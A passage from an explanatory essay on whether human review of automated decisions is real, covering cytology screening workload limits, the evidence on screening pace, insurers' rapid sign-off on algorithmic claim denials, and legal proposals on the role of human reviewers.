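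Laboratories and inspectors then disagreed about how to count a slide that needed both kinds of reading, until the FDA settled the question in 2010. The times in the table follow from the limit of 100 counted slides in eight hours.

| What the screener reads | Counts as | Average time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the areas the machine selected | 0.5 slides | 2.4 minutes |
| The whole slide, without the machine | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
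| The selected areas, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

A screener gets three times as long for a slide that looks suspicious as for one that doesn't. If one slide in five needs a full reading, the daily limit is about 143 slides. An insurer's fixed handle time has no such allowance, so a medical director who doubts a recommendation has to take the extra minutes from other cases.

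### Whether the limits worked

The best evidence on pace comes from an experiment by Elsheikh et al. with three screeners using the ThinPrep system at an Indianapolis laboratory. They first worked at their usual speed, then as fast as they felt was safe, and finally towards an individual goal about 15% higher. The screeners' colleagues re-read every slide.

| | Usual speed | Final phase |
|---|---|---|
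| Slides per day | 88 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides read in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Missed abnormalities that colleagues found | 11 | 21 |

The screeners said they had begun to treat doubtful cells as normal. Two of them used a timer to keep up the pace. They sometimes couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. The researchers had told them the goal was not a quota, but the screeners treated it as one.

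The numbers are weaker evidence than the interviews. The increase in missed abnormalities was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It became significant when Elsheikh and colleagues tripled the counts to allow for errors that the second reading had missed, but multiplying the counts does not add evidence. The paper's totals for the final phase also disagree. The three screeners' separate results imply that 8.6% of slides were abnormal, while the combined count implies 9.7%. The abnormal share fell by either figure, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

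If the drop is real, the legal limit is too high. Under the 2010 counting rule, the final pace was equivalent to about 83 slides in 6.7 hours, just under the cap of 84. The American Society of Cytopathology recommends that laboratories average no more than 70 counted slides a day (Elsheikh, 2015). It also recommends that screeners fully read at least 15% of the slides the machine has scanned, or twice the percentage that turn out abnormal, whichever is higher. A minimum for full readings is a better target than a minimum override rate, because a screener who picks slides at random to meet the reading minimum still has to read them.

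It is harder to tell whether CLIA made women safer. Moriarty considers workload limits one of the main reasons smear reading has improved since 1988, though she also says the original numbers had no scientific backing. Imaging machines, better slide preparation and tests for the virus that causes most cervical cancer arrived in the same period, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the limits.

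Enforcement has been uneven. Regulators closed ten cytology laboratories between 1992 and 1994, fewer than 1% of the total, according to the CDC. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory discover its own breach of the limit. He estimated that laboratories set 95% to 99% of their screeners' individual limits at the maximum, which suggests that many supervisors treat the individual assessment as a formality. Elsheikh writes that some laboratories avoid the ban on performance targets by calling the targets "expectations".

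Most laboratories don't seem to need the full allowance. In a New York survey cited by ASCP (2012), a professional society for pathologists, only 3 of 67 laboratories reported rates above 90 slides a day. Other countries set lower limits, including 80 in Canada, 70 in Australia and 32 in Britain, according to PathologyOutlines. New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), proposed a limit of 80 in its revised standards in August. Gary Gill, a cytology consultant, supported lower limits but warned in *Automated Cytology Workload* (2012) that "adjusting numbers alone is insufficient."

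The counting problem is also coming back, because laboratories are adopting a newer AI system that shows screeners a gallery of suspicious cells. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, a 2026 report on the system's use, cites staff shortages and tight deadlines as reasons for seeking such help. A regulator will have to decide how much time to allow for reviewing each gallery.

Under a similar cap of 100 cases a day, a medical director using PXDX could have signed about 4,200 denials in two months, whereas Cheryl Dopke signed 121,000. A cap for insurers would have to weight cases by the time they take, since a duplicate bill takes seconds and a disputed operation may take an hour. Insurers would then have an incentive to classify as many cases as possible as quick ones.

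### A glance at everything or a close look at a few

An organisation that can't review every case properly has to choose which cases its reviewers spend time on. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 100 hours on 300,000 denials. In that time, they could have reviewed 1,500 of them for four minutes each.

Suppose that 10% of the denials are wrong and that finding an error takes five minutes of looking on average. Lijo's curve for the detection rate then gives these results:

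| | 1.2 seconds on all 300,000 | Four minutes on 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials among the cases reviewed | 30,000 | 150 |
| Errors caught if review starts immediately | 120 | 83 |
| Errors caught if opening the file takes 30 seconds | 0 | 76 |

On this curve, the first seconds of looking at a case are the most productive. Spreading them over as many cases as possible therefore works best when the error is visible on the first screen, such as a bill for the wrong patient. If the reviewer has to open a file to see the evidence, a glance achieves nothing, and it is better to review fewer cases in depth.

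Neither approach directly corrects many wrong denials, since over 99% of them remain in every version. The sample is mainly useful for showing what causes the errors. If a quarter of them came from one diagnosis missing from Cigna's list, reviewers would find about 19 examples in the sample, and correcting the list could help 7,500 patients. The company could also hold all the letters until it had seen the results. The sample is useless if nobody acts on it. According to the Israeli officers, their army responded to the errors in its sample by relying more heavily on Lavender.

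Reviewing a sample of cases helps a patient outside the sample only if she shares a problem with someone in it. Her chance of selection here is 1 in 200. Sampling can therefore supplement a duty to consider each patient's circumstances, but can't fulfil that duty. It makes most sense for decisions that the law allows to be automatic, such as approvals.

### Whether to drop the signature

If an organisation won't pay for real review, it might be more honest to admit that the software decides. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* supports much of this argument, though Green does not think that removing the person is enough by itself. Green examined 41 policies and found two flaws: people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect, and the policies still make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can therefore buy a bad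 tool, add a reviewer and blame the reviewer when the tool fails.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject that justification. Under such a rule, an agency that planned to give reviewers 72 seconds per case would first have to show what errors they could catch in that time.

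Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state why a person is involved in an automated decision, though they take no position on whether people or algorithms should decide. The person's role determines which powers they need. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains a decision must understand it but doesn't need to be able to change it. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs neither ability, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that designers would be reluctant to admit that this is the person's role. They suggest lighter supervision for organisations that define the role convincingly, and fines or a presumption of bad faith for those that refuse or mislead.

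Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further and argues that the law should sometimes take people out of the loop. Lobel finds it puzzling that lawmakers keep requiring a person despite considerable evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. The argument is strong where tests have shown that the software alone is more accurate than the software with a reviewer, as in the face-matching experiment, but an insurer that has never measured its error rate can't rely on it.

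The main objection to open automation is that it removes the last person who could refuse. Even weak review may be better than none. In Michigan, for example, fraud findings that a person had reviewed were wrong less often than fully automated ones. Staff can also resist a bad policy, as Debby Day did, or tell reporters about it.

This is a good reason to keep people involved in the decision, but it only weakly supports keeping a signature that takes a second. A person can refuse only if they know enough to object and can do so without losing their job. An organisation could openly let software make the routine decisions, and give a smaller group of reviewers enough time to examine the doubtful ones and the authority to stop the whole system. This would save reviewers' time without pretending that they had read everything. However, some people would receive a denial that nobody had looked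 at, which many of the new state laws on insurance forbid.

Recent proposals have mostly kept the human reviewer. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI, from the White House's policy framework to state bills, and questions whether it keeps anyone accountable. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways human review fails and finds that the failures are often outside the reviewer's control. It recommends that British and European law account for these different failures when assigning responsibility, so that the reviewer does not become a scapegoat.

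American railway regulation could be a model for a more demanding rule. According to Crootof and colleagues, it requires designers of automatic train controls to plan for operators' limited memory and attention, and to build systems that warn operators early enough to act and show them what the system is doing and why. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance in a form they can compare with what happens in service. An insurer, for example, might record that a medical director needs four minutes per case and catches 80% of wrong recommendations. It could then use planted cases to test these assumptions.
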